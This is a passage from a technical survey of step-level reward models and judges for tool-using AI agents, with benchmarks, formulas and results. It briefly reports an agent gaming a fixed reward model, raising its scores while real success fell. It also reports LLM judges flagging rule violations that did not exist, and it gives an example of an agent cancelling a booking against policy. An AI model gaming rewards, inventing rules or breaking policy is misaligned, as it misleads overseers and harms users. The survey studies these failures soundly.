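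$$\hat s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{arguments with the same name and value}}{\text{distinct argument names in the two calls}}.$$

A reference call with no matching call contributes zero. Suppose the airline assistant should call a flight-change tool with a booking number, a new flight and a cabin class. If it gets only the flight wrong, it scores 2/3. It would get the same score if it got only the cabin class wrong, although that is a much smaller problem for the customer.

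When Li, Tu and colleagues trained a model to predict these scores directly, it learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They then trained models to pick the better response in each of 30,000 pairs. The resulting models were up to 14.28% more accurate at comparing responses. However, a model that only compares responses can't reject both, so it picks one even if both tool calls would cancel the wrong booking.

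### Choosing a call in the middle of a run

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can choose the right action partway through a run. Each test case contains the history $h_t$, the tool descriptions, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. The reward model sees the results of earlier calls but not the result of either candidate action.

They built the pairs in two ways. In the first, a model follows a known correct run and proposes its own action at one step, which becomes the wrong option if it differs in substance from the reference. In the second, a language model finds the first mistake in a complete failed run, with the help of a reference solution, and writes a corrected action. The second kind of pair is more realistic because the history can contain the agent's own detours.

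Both methods can produce bad labels. An action that differs from the reference may be just as good, and a proposed correction may not work. The researchers therefore had GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku vote on whether the "correct" action was really better. They kept pairs with three votes in favour, discarded those with three against, and had people check some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 verified pairs, human judgements agreed with the labels 96% of the time.

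The benchmark has just under 1,000 pairs, of which 445 form the test set. Li, Yao and colleagues used the rest to train their own reward models, all based on the small model Qwen3-4B. These training pairs came only from BFCL and ToolSandbox, two of the four sources.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
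| Gemini-2.5-flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Web-Shepherd | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

*Percentage of pairs in which the model chose the correct action. Guessing would give 50%.*

The specially trained model has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, while GPT-5, Claude and Gemini all average about 84%. It still improved much on GTA and ToolTalk, which were absent from its training data. Two other versions, trained to imitate correct answers, got worse on both.

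Oddly, GPT-5 scored below 50% on the BFCL test pairs, even though it had helped check the labels. There were only 111 of these pairs, so its score could be the result of guessing with slightly bad luck, but the other two commercial models did no better.

One BFCL case suggests a possible reason. A user asks an agent to copy some files, and the agent gives the copy command their full paths. That would work on an ordinary computer, but this tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the agent has to change folder first. General models may assume that the command works as usual, while a model trained on BFCL can learn the benchmark's unusual rules. The trained model could also have learned habits of the model that wrote the corrections, which would be less useful outside the benchmark.

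ToolPRMBench scores seem to matter in practice. When Li, Yao and colleagues used different reward models for best-of-8 selection on GTA and BFCL, those with higher scores generally improved the agent more. Those that scored below 50% often made the agent worse than it was without them.

### Scoring a call once its result is known

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a model that scores each call after reading the tool's output. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to label the training data. It marked each call for *necessity*, meaning that the call helped to complete the task, and *quality*, meaning that the agent used the tool properly. Each mark is 0 or 1, and the label is their product:

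$$s_i=s_i^{\text{necessity}}\times s_i^{\text{quality}}.$$

A redundant call therefore scores zero even if it is flawless. In one of their examples, an agent writes a program to add the first 100 whole numbers, then writes a second program for the same sum. The second is correct but unnecessary. The quality mark is also strict, with a slightly ambiguous search query getting 0, just like an irrelevant one.

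Both marks were useful when Ma and colleagues trained search agents with the scores. Agents trained on quality alone had the lowest accuracy, probably because they searched too often. Training on necessity alone reduced the number of searches, but training on both gave the best accuracy.

The labels contain some hindsight, since DeepSeek-R1 read the whole run before marking any call. The reward model reads only as far as the current result, so it has to predict a judgement that may depend on later events. Training on these labels could help the model recognize a search that looked sensible but didn't help, though it could also make the model penalize a reasonable search for bad luck.

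Neither mark covers whether the action is allowed. Suppose an airline customer asks for a cancellation that company policy forbids. A cancellation call with the right booking number might still score 1, because it does what the customer wanted. Ma and colleagues developed the method for factual questions and mathematics, where this problem rarely arises, and they acknowledge that two yes-or-no marks may be too simple for more complex tasks.

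*SCI-PRM* (2026), which checks scientific reasoning, gives the scorer the tool's type, the details of the call, its output and the agent's reasoning, so the scorer can notice when an agent draws a conclusion that the output doesn't support. One step may also contain several claims, only one of which is wrong. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes checking each claim separately against the recorded evidence and assigning its score to the step that produced it.

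A failed call doesn't always mean the agent did something wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. The agent gets full credit for its work, even though the user's goal isn't met.

### Labelling a whole run

AgentProcessBench is the most detailed test of these judgements for tool-using agents. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by giving 200 tasks to five agents. The tasks cover factual questions, web research, tool use and customer service. People labelled every agent step as right (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1).

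Fan and colleagues present their benchmark as the first human-labelled one for the effectiveness of individual steps in tool-using runs. That claim needs some qualification, because ToolComp, Scale Labs' benchmark for multi-step tool use, also has human-verified step labels.

The annotators' 89.1% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which corrects for chance agreement. The annotators could see suggestions from language models, so a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the suggestions. Their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, so the suggestions may have raised agreement a little, but they don't explain most of it.

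The instructions for the models under test add detail for difficult cases. A judge should consider only what the agent knew at the time. Repeating a failed action without a meaningful change usually receives −1, and later steps that depend on a mistake also receive −1.

These rules explain the correctness labels for Run A:

| Step in Run A | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the booking | +1 | The result gives the assistant information it needs |
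| 2. Query the fare rules (timeout) | 0 | The query was sensible and the failure came from outside |
| 3. Query again (rule comes back) | +1 | The query obtains the missing rule |
| 4. Cancel anyway | −1 | The assistant breaks the rule it has just read |
| 5. Announce a refund | −1 | The announcement depends on the forbidden cancellation |

The third label is debatable. Timeouts are often temporary, so retrying once is sensible even before the result is known, but a strict reader could choose −1 because the assistant repeated a failed query without changing it. A third or fourth identical attempt would be harder to defend.

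The fourth step could also be ambiguous if the task were worded differently. Under the instructions, an agent earns +1 for carrying out a user's specific request, even if this departs from the overall goal. In Run A the customer asked for a cancellation only if the fare rules allowed it, so the cancellation breaks both the request and the rules. If the customer had asked for a cancellation without that condition, the +1 for following the request would conflict with the −1 for breaking policy.

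Because mistakes carry forward, the assistant gets no credit for clearly and politely announcing a refund it should never have offered. A −1 label therefore doesn't always mark a new mistake. Someone looking for the cause of the failure needs to find the first −1, which in Run A is on the cancellation.

### How well language models reproduce the labels

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. *Step accuracy* is the share of all steps that a judge labels correctly. *First-error accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge correctly identifies the first mistake or reports that there was none.

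| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4 | 42.1 |

*Percentages, averaged over the benchmark.*

Step accuracy makes the weaker judges look better than they are. The published shares of each label imply that roughly 63% of steps are labeled +1. A judge that marked every step as correct would therefore score higher than Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.3-70B, and only about six points below the best open model in the test.

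High step accuracy can also hide a failure to find the original mistake. Suppose a ten-step run goes wrong at step 5 and every later step depends on that mistake. A judge that marks only steps 6 through 10 as wrong gets nine of the ten labels right but misidentifies the first error. Training an agent on those labels would still reward the action that caused the failure.

On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by about 11 to 22. In the customer-service tasks, first mistakes tended to come late, often because the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request. In the question-answering tasks, many agents went wrong at the first step, for example with a badly formatted call.

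Even the strongest judges were too generous, giving +1 to many steps that people had marked 0 or −1. The best open model did this more often than the best commercial one. Judges easily missed small factual errors and policy violations in long texts, and they also overlooked repeated actions and subtle misuse of tools. Sometimes they made the opposite mistake and reported violations of rules that did not exist.

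Neutral steps were the hardest to label. It may not be clear whether a search was useful until the agent uses what it found or finishes without using it. But the judge is instructed to ignore what happened later. Some disagreement about these steps therefore comes from the task itself, and a better judge wouldn't necessarily remove it.

The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of an agent's ability, because weak agents can score high by giving up before they make many mistakes.

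### A scorer that runs its own checks

The judges in AgentProcessBench have to rely on the recorded results. Qiu and colleagues designed DataPRM, their reward model for data analysis, to investigate for itself so that it could deal with two situations that general process reward models handle poorly.

The first is a *silent error*, where code runs normally but produces the wrong result, as with the missing risk zone on the saved map. The second is a *grounding error*, where the agent guesses wrong about its data and learns from the failure. For example, it might ask for a column called "dataset", get an error because no such column exists, and then look up the real names. General reward models often gave such steps low scores, even in runs that later reached the correct answer.

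DataPRM works much like an agent. It reads the history, the new step with its result, and its own earlier verdicts. It can then write and run code and inspect the output, repeatedly if needed, before giving a score and an explanation. Two extra tools let it query other models about documents and images. Access to earlier verdicts helps keep its scores consistent, but a wrong verdict could also influence later ones.

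DataPRM scores a correct step 1, a mistake that the agent can correct after seeing the result 0.5, and an irrecoverable error 0. The 0.5 differs from the neutral label in AgentProcessBench because the agent did make a mistake. A timeout fits neither of DataPRM's error categories well, and Qiu and colleagues removed timeouts from its training data.

In tests, DataPRM had to choose the best of 16 runs by a much larger agent model. On DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, the runs it chose were correct 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for majority voting and 39.8% when the agent model scored its own runs. DataPRM has 4 billion parameters, but it also beat a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained for mathematics, which reached 29.1%. On ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM beat a general language-model judge by 1.3 percentage points, or one task out of 78.

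Another experiment shows how much the ability to run checks contributed.

| Version of the scorer | Accuracy on DABStep, best of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 38.9 |
| Several rounds of code, with no access to the environment | 38.9 |
| One round of code in the environment | 39.8 |
| Several rounds of code in the environment | 39.8 |
| DataPRM, which adds the middle score of 0.5 | 40.9 |

Interaction with the environment added only 0.9 points here, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as critical. The middle score added another 1.1. The version that only reasoned about the record already had most of DataPRM's advantage over the mathematics model, which suggests that training on data-analysis runs mattered more than either feature.

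The checks also take time and computation. DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens per sample, three times as many as GenPRM, a general reward model that only reasons. It took 24.7 seconds per sample, compared with 14.9 for GenPRM, although running checks in parallel reduced the effective time to 3.3 seconds.

Data analysis suits this approach because the scorer can work on a separate copy of the files. Developers can let an agent try several actions in separate copies, score each one with its result and keep the best, so a score given after an action can still prevent a mistake. A scorer for the airline assistant could safely look up the fare rules, but it couldn't cancel a real booking to find out what a cancellation does.

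With its own lookup, the scorer would also see facts that the assistant never saw. If the assistant falsely claimed that the rules allowed a cancellation, the scorer could catch the error. But if the assistant refused without checking the rules and happened to be right, giving it credit would again reward a guess.

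## How step scores are learned

Labelling steps by hand, as people did for AgentProcessBench, is expensive, so most reward models for agents learn from automatically computed scores. Developers usually compute these scores from the outcomes of many runs, but they can also use a known correct answer or an earlier version of the agent.

### Continuing from the same step

The most direct way to estimate a step's Q score is the one Lee and colleagues used for PRInTS: let the agent continue from that step several times and record how often it succeeds. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, used this method earlier to train tool-using agents. They had an agent continue $N=5$ times from each step and averaged the final rewards $R_i$:

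$$\hat Q(h_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i.$$

One method compared the agent's actions with those in successful runs by GPT-4. If the agent's action scored clearly lower and its run ended worse, the pair of actions became training data. Training on these pairs raised the agent's average reward across a simulated shop, database queries and household tasks to 69.4, compared with 66.4 for a method that compares only whole runs.

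Suppose the airline assistant has just read the 24-hour rule in Run A. Six of eight continuations from that point succeed, so the estimated success rate is 6/8 = 0.75. The standard error, the typical gap between such an estimate and the true value, is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15. The true value here is 0.70, well within that range. After the forbidden cancellation, all eight continuations fail. Eight failures would still occur about 6% of the time if the true success rate were 30%, but the drop from 0.75 is large enough to identify the cancellation as the damaging step.

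Smaller differences take far more continuations to detect. The second rules query raises the assistant's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.66, and measuring that difference with a standard error half its size would take about 500 continuations from each point. Individual labels don't have to be this precise, though, because a reward model learns from many of them. A model that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average label for similar steps, so random errors partly cancel out.

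Xiong and colleagues checked their scores in the simulated shop against handwritten rules for rating each page. The scores and the rules agreed on which of two actions was better in up to 82% of pairs. But the test covered only pairs whose estimated scores differed by more than 0.35, so it provides little evidence about close decisions.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Running eight continuations after each of the first four steps would add 32 partial runs just to label Run A. Xiong and colleagues report that training took three times as long as with the whole-run method. To save time, they trained a reward model on 70,000 scored actions from the shop and used it in place of new continuations. With this model, the agent's reward in the shop was 68.9, compared with 67.4 without step scores and 71.3 with new continuations.

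### Restoring the environment

Every continuation must start with the environment as it was at the chosen step. If one continuation cancels an airline booking, the developer must restore the booking before running the next. The seat must still be free, and the customer must be at the same point in the conversation. The clock must also be reset, because a booking made 23 hours ago could pass a 24-hour cancellation deadline between two continuations.

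Repeating the earlier actions doesn't always recreate the history. In Run A, the first rules query timed out and the second succeeded. If each query has a 20% chance of timing out, repeating them would produce that sequence only 16% of the time. A developer could instead give the agent the recorded results and a fresh copy of the database. That works before step 4 because the agent has only read from the database. After the cancellation, the copy has to include that change.

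A simulated airline allows this, but a real one generally doesn't. Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that developers have the most difficulty producing step scores for the agents that most need them.

Choudhury avoids restarts in the middle of a run. The agent attempts each task several times from the beginning, and a program groups the runs that contain the same history and action. If $G(h,a)$ is such a group, the label is

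$$\hat Q(h,a)=\frac{1}{|G(h,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(h,a)}\gamma^{m_\tau}R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the run's final reward, $m_\tau$ is the number of steps that remained after the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later successes count for less. Choudhury rescales these labels to lie between 0 and 1 and trains a reward model, AgentPRM, to predict them. Xi and colleagues later used the same name for a reward model that learns differently.

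Grouping works only if the exact same history recurs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, argue that this rarely happens in open-ended language tasks. A customer who words one reply differently creates a new history. If Run A's history occurs only once, all five steps get a label of 0, including the three sensible ones before the cancellation. The reward model can correct this only by learning from similar steps in other runs.

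Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks with commands such as "go to shelf 1". In each of three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter agent produced 10,000 runs, a reward model learned from them, and the agent then trained on the reward model's scores. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when the agent proposed 16 actions at each step and executed the one with the highest score.

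The rounds have to be repeated because a reward model's value estimates are for the agent that produced its training runs. When Choudhury kept training an agent against one fixed reward model, success fell from 82% to 70% while the reward model's scores kept rising. The agent had moved into situations where those scores were no longer reliable.

### Search trees

Xia and colleagues use continuations more selectively. For each training task, they build a tree in which the nodes are histories and the branches are actions. A search starts at the task instruction and repeatedly moves to the child node $j$ with the highest

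$$V_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\text{parent}}}{1+N_j}},$$

where $V_j$ is the node's estimated value, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ determines how strongly the search favours nodes it has rarely visited. At the end of a branch, the agent proposes several next actions, and the search merges identical ones. The agent then finishes the task several times from each new node, and the average reward becomes that node's first value. Finally, the search updates every node on the path back to the start. If an expansion adds $k$ nodes with values $V_i$, the update is

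$$V\leftarrow\frac{V N+\sum_{i=1}^{k}V_i}{N+k},\qquad N\leftarrow N+k.$$

Merging identical actions saves work but can distort the estimates. Suppose that, once the fare rule is known, ten proposals contain seven identical refusals and three identical cancellations. The assistant's chance of success is 0.70, but the tree gets one node for refusing, worth 1, and one for cancelling, worth 0, which average 0.50. Later searches raise the estimate because they return more often to the branch that looks better. The tree's values so depend partly on the search procedure and can differ from the agent's ordinary chance of success.

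Xia and colleagues discarded rarely visited nodes and trained AgentRM on the values of the rest. They compared it with two reward models that take less work to build: an "implicit" model that learned only from the final rewards of 16 complete runs per task, and an 8-billion-parameter language model used as a judge without further training. Each reward model chose the run it scored highest out of five. The table also includes greedy decoding, in which the agent always writes the most likely next token.

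| Method | Nine tasks overall | Science tasks | Planning problems | Tool queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 52.7 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 76.1 |
| Reward model trained on tree values | 61.5 | 50.1 | 33.3 | 82.1 |
| Implicit reward model | 54.7 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 81.2 |
| Untrained judge | 52.1 | 29.3 | 22.9 | 83.1 |

*Average task score. The overall figure gives larger test sets more weight.*

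The tree values gave the best overall result, although all three reward models did worse than greedy decoding on the planning problems. AgentRM reached an overall score of 57.6 with only 4,000 labelled states, and its performance kept rising up to 353,000 states.

The reward model was trained on runs from an 8-billion-parameter agent, yet it improved a 70-billion-parameter agent by 12.6 points. Strictly, value estimates apply only to the agent that produced the runs, but here they also helped choose among another agent's attempts.

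Tree search has the same reset problem as repeated continuation, since each expansion starts from an earlier node. Choudhury considered tree search but preferred complete runs, which many processes can collect independently. Tree search needs more coordination because each search depends on the results of previous ones.

### Learning from successive predictions

Xi and colleagues need neither restarts nor matching histories. Their version of AgentPRM uses temporal-difference learning, in which later predictions help to correct earlier ones. Let $M_t$ be the model's current estimate of the Q score at step $t$. The change from one step to the next is

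$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma M_t-M_{t-1},$$

where the reward $r_t$ is zero until the end of the run. The training target for a step before the last is

$$\hat Q_t=M_{t-1}+\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\delta_{t+k}.$$

The final step's target is simply the outcome. A higher $\lambda$ gives later changes more influence, and Xi and colleagues set it to 0.95.

Suppose a partly trained model scores the airline assistant's second rules query 0.66 and the forbidden cancellation 0.40. The last step of Run A has a known outcome of 0. Taking that outcome as the final estimate and setting $\gamma=1$, the cancellation's target is

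$$0.40+0.95\,(0-0.40)=0.02.$$

The query's target is

$$0.66+0.95\,(0.40-0.66)+0.95^2\,(0-0.40)\approx 0.05.$$

That is far too low for a sensible query. In Run B, the assistant makes the same query and then succeeds, so the query's target is 0.66 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.98. If 70% of runs end like Run B and 30% like Run A, the targets average about 0.70, which is the correct value once the rule is known. In runs this short, with a $\lambda$ of 0.95, most of the information still comes from the final outcome, so the method needs several runs per task. Xi and colleagues used 16.

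They train the model on two losses, one for promise (value) and one for progress (advantage):

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2+\beta\Big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\Big]^2.$$

The two terms had equal weight, with $\beta=1$. If the model overestimates every step in a run by 0.1, the second term is zero because the changes between steps are still correct. If it places the drop in Run A on the wrong step, both terms penalize it. The trained model still returns a single estimate of promise, so progress affects training but isn't a separate score.

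The progress term relies on the assumption that every action has one fixed result, so it can penalize the assistant for retrying a query that unexpectedly times out again.

In the widest beam search with a 3-billion-parameter agent, AgentPRM achieved 76.0% success in a simulated shop, compared with 54.5% for a reward model that assigned each run's outcome to its steps. The gap was also large in TextCraft, a crafting game (56.7% against 44.3%), but less than one percentage point in BabyAI, a grid world. The test sets had only 90 to 100 tasks each.

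Xi and colleagues also compared their training labels with labels from repeated continuation. Continuation used 1.9 times as many tokens in the shopping environment and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI. Reward models trained on its labels did slightly worse in beam search, scoring 70.5% against 76.0% in the shopping environment and 88.3% against 89.8% in BabyAI.

That comparison is weaker evidence against continuation than it looks. The version they tested labelled a step 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeded, so a step with a 10% chance of success would get the top label 81% of the time. Averaging the outcomes, as Xiong and colleagues did, would have preserved the difference between a weak step and a strong one. The paper's claim of more than eightfold efficiency refers to the computation an agent needs to sample runs when the finished reward model chooses among them, not to labelling.

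### Preferences between whole runs

Liu and colleagues start with less information: which of two runs of the same task ended better. Their method, iStar, trains a reward model alongside the agent. This reward model is itself a language model that assigns probabilities to actions. It scores an action by how much likelier the action is under the reward model, $\pi_\phi$, than under the agent's previous version, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

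$$r(h_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

For a better run $\tau^+$ and a worse run $\tau^-$, the reward model minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t\in\tau^+}r(h_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in\tau^-}r(h_t,a_t)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training language models on preferences, to runs with several steps. The loss counts only what the agent wrote and ignores the text of tool results.

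The first three steps of Runs A and B are the same, so their scores cancel out when the runs are compared. The reward model can reduce the loss only by making the refusal more likely or by making the cancellation and refund announcement less likely. Suppose it raises the probability of refusing from 0.70 to 0.85 and lowers that of cancelling from 0.30 to 0.15. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the refusal scores about +0.010 and the cancellation about −0.035.

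This comparison doesn't determine how to divide the blame between the cancellation and the announcement, because only the sum of their scores matters. Liu and colleagues argue that their loss is equivalent to learning a reward for each step, but that doesn't guarantee that the rewards identify the actual mistake. The model has to learn that from other runs. Most pairs of real runs also diverge earlier than A and B. If every attempt at a task fails, there is no better run to learn from.

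During training, the agent attempts each task eight times. Liu and colleagues rescale the step scores and the final outcome scores separately across all eight attempts. They then credit each step with the sum of its own score and its attempt's outcome score. A good step in a failed attempt can therefore receive more credit than a bad step in the same attempt.

| Training method | Simulated shop | Box-pushing puzzle |
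|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step scores added to outcomes before rescaling | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Separate scores for every token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

*Success rates in percent, from one training run each.*

The differences come from single training runs, so some may be due to chance. Averaged over three runs, iStar reached 86.5% in the shop and 91.7% in the puzzle, compared with 77.4% and 86.3% for training on outcomes alone. A method that groups identical states reached 84.1% in the shop, and its range of results across training runs overlapped with iStar's.

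iStar can also use outcomes that have no definite right answer. In SOTOPIA, where two agents pursue private goals in a conversation, Liu and colleagues counted a run as good if it scored above 6 out of 10 for goal completion. In the harder scenarios, the average score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these improvements as 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

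The method needs no step labels or extra runs, but it requires a second model during training. Liu and colleagues report that the second model adds relatively little computation, because the agent's own attempts account for most of the total.

### Clues traced back from the answer

For some search questions, a developer can work backwards from the correct answer. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model each question with its verified answer, and the model searched the web for the facts that connect the two. A language model could then score each step of an agent's run using these facts as a list of clues.

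In one example, the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. The clues include its use of ceramides, its purchase by L'Oréal, and the fact that L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, graduated in 1904. Each step starts with a score of 1.0, and the scorer applies these changes:

| What the agent does | Change |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Correctly rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
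| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

Several changes can apply to one step, but the total must stay between 0 and 2:

$$r_t=\text{clip}\Big(1.0+\sum_j\Delta_j,\;0,\;2\Big).$$

In the CeraVe example, the agent found strong evidence for the right brand but still failed. Step 22 linked ceramides to CeraVe and scored 1.8. Step 35 verified both the L'Oréal purchase and Schueller's graduation, and would have scored 2.6 without the limit. At step 56, the agent abandoned this evidence and returned to a wrong candidate, which scored 0.2. Its wrong final answer scored 0. A label based only on the outcome would have rated all four steps as equally bad.

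Lu and colleagues scored 8,500 runs, 3,000 of which had failed. Nearly 10% of the steps in failed runs scored above 1.0, and about 4% of the steps in successful runs scored below 1.0. Most steps therefore received the neutral score, and the clues changed the training signal for only a small part of each run.

They first trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, ABSeeker, to imitate the scored runs, giving each step the weight

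$$w(r_t)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-2(r_t-1)}}.$$

A neutral step has a weight of 1, the best steps about 1.76, and the worst about 0.24. Because even the worst steps have a positive weight, the agent still learns to imitate mistakes at this stage, but less strongly. Reinforcement learning, which came next, can discourage those mistakes.

On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, weighted imitation reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for ordinary imitation. Reinforcement learning with the step scores then reached 37.3%, compared with 33.5% when the same starting model learned from whole-run rewards. In reinforcement learning, step scores also outperformed whole-run rewards by 2 to 5 points on all four other benchmarks. The paper's headline figure of 55.3% on BrowseComp includes a separate technique that clears the agent's context when it fills up, so the step scores account for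 only part of that result.

Lu and colleagues say that the method suppresses redundant actions, but the scoring rules contain no deduction for redundancy. An unnecessary search without an obvious error can get the neutral score, and a step that re-verifies a known clue could earn another 0.8. During reinforcement learning, the agent's runs became longer than with whole-run rewards. Lu and colleagues interpret this as better exploration, which the higher accuracy supports, but repeated verification could also have lengthened the runs.

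The method also assumes that the question and answer determine a single chain of evidence. An agent that reaches the answer by another route may get little credit for its intermediate steps. Because the scorer needs the correct answer, it can't score an agent's work on a new question whose answer isn't known. To do that, a developer would have to train a separate reward model on the scorer's outputs.

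### Comparing an agent with its earlier version

Oh and colleagues propose a way to score steps without training a reward model. Their score, "progress advantage", compares the probabilities that an agent assigns to its actions with those assigned by the reference model, the version of the agent before reinforcement learning.

The idea follows from how developers commonly train agents. They reward success but penalize the agent for moving too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each point in a run, the ideal agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi$ to maximize

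$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\left[Q(h,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Q$ includes the effect of future penalties. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a\mid h)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)-V(h)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $V(h)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$V(h)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

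Dividing the solution by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}=Q(h,a)-V(h)=A(h,a).$$

Training therefore makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the advantage can be inferred from the size of the change.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse a forbidden cancellation or carry it out. Refusing has a Q score of 1, cancelling has a score of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Ideal training raises the probability of refusing to 0.881 and lowers the probability of cancelling to 0.119. The refusal then scores 0.5 × log(0.881/0.5) = +0.28, and the cancellation scores −0.72.

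The two scores differ by exactly 1, as they should, but each is 0.16 higher than the ordinary advantages of +0.12 and −0.88. The ordinary calculation subtracts the agent's average success rate of 0.88, while the formula subtracts 0.72 because its $V$ also includes the penalty. This doesn't affect the ranking of actions at the same point, but it gives an agent's typical action a score above zero.

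Earlier work used the same ratio as an estimate of the reward for each action. Since $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next history, that reward is

$$r(h_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}+V(h_t)-\mathbb E[V(h_{t+1})].$$

If every action has one fixed result, the expected value of the next history is also its actual value. Summing the rewards over a run then cancels every $V$ except the one at the start. That value is the same for every attempt at the task, so the summed ratios rank the attempts in the same order as their total rewards.

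This cancellation fails when the tool result is random. Ignoring the penalty, the actual value after the airline assistant's second query is 0.04 above the expected value if the rule comes back and 0.16 below it if the query times out. The agent's action probabilities contain no information about this difference, which is due to luck. The ratio therefore no longer gives the reward, but it still gives the advantage, because $Q$ already averages over the possible results. Unlike the progress term of Xi and colleagues, the ratio wouldn't penalize the assistant for a second timeout.

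Oh and colleagues calculate the ratio for each token the agent writes, using a released model and its public base version. They then combine these ratios into a score for the run. They choose the combination rule that works best for each task, which somewhat favours their method. The results below are for the best of eight runs, and each cell gives Gemma4-4B first and Qwen3.5-9B second.

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Average of the eight runs | ThinkPRM-14B, a reward model for reasoning | Progress advantage | Perfect selection |
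|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 19.0 / 42.5 | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 40.0 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 |
| WebShop | 32.0 / 21.0 | 41.6 / 26.4 | 43.0 / 33.0 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 48.5 / 94.8 | 38.8 / 89.0 | 44.3 / 88.7 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 34.0 / 60.0 | 34.5 / 64.8 | 28.0 / 58.0 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 |
| Average | 33.4 / 54.6 | 33.1 / 54.7 | 33.6 / 54.9 | 38.8 / 62.1 | 45.4 / 67.5 |

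*Success rates in percent.*

On average, progress advantage beat greedy decoding by 5.4 points for Gemma and 7.5 for Qwen. All of the gain came from WebShop and the airline tasks. Progress advantage equalled greedy decoding on BFCL and fell below it on AgentDojo, where even perfect selection from the eight runs only matched greedy decoding. Progress advantage still chose better runs on AgentDojo than random selection would have.

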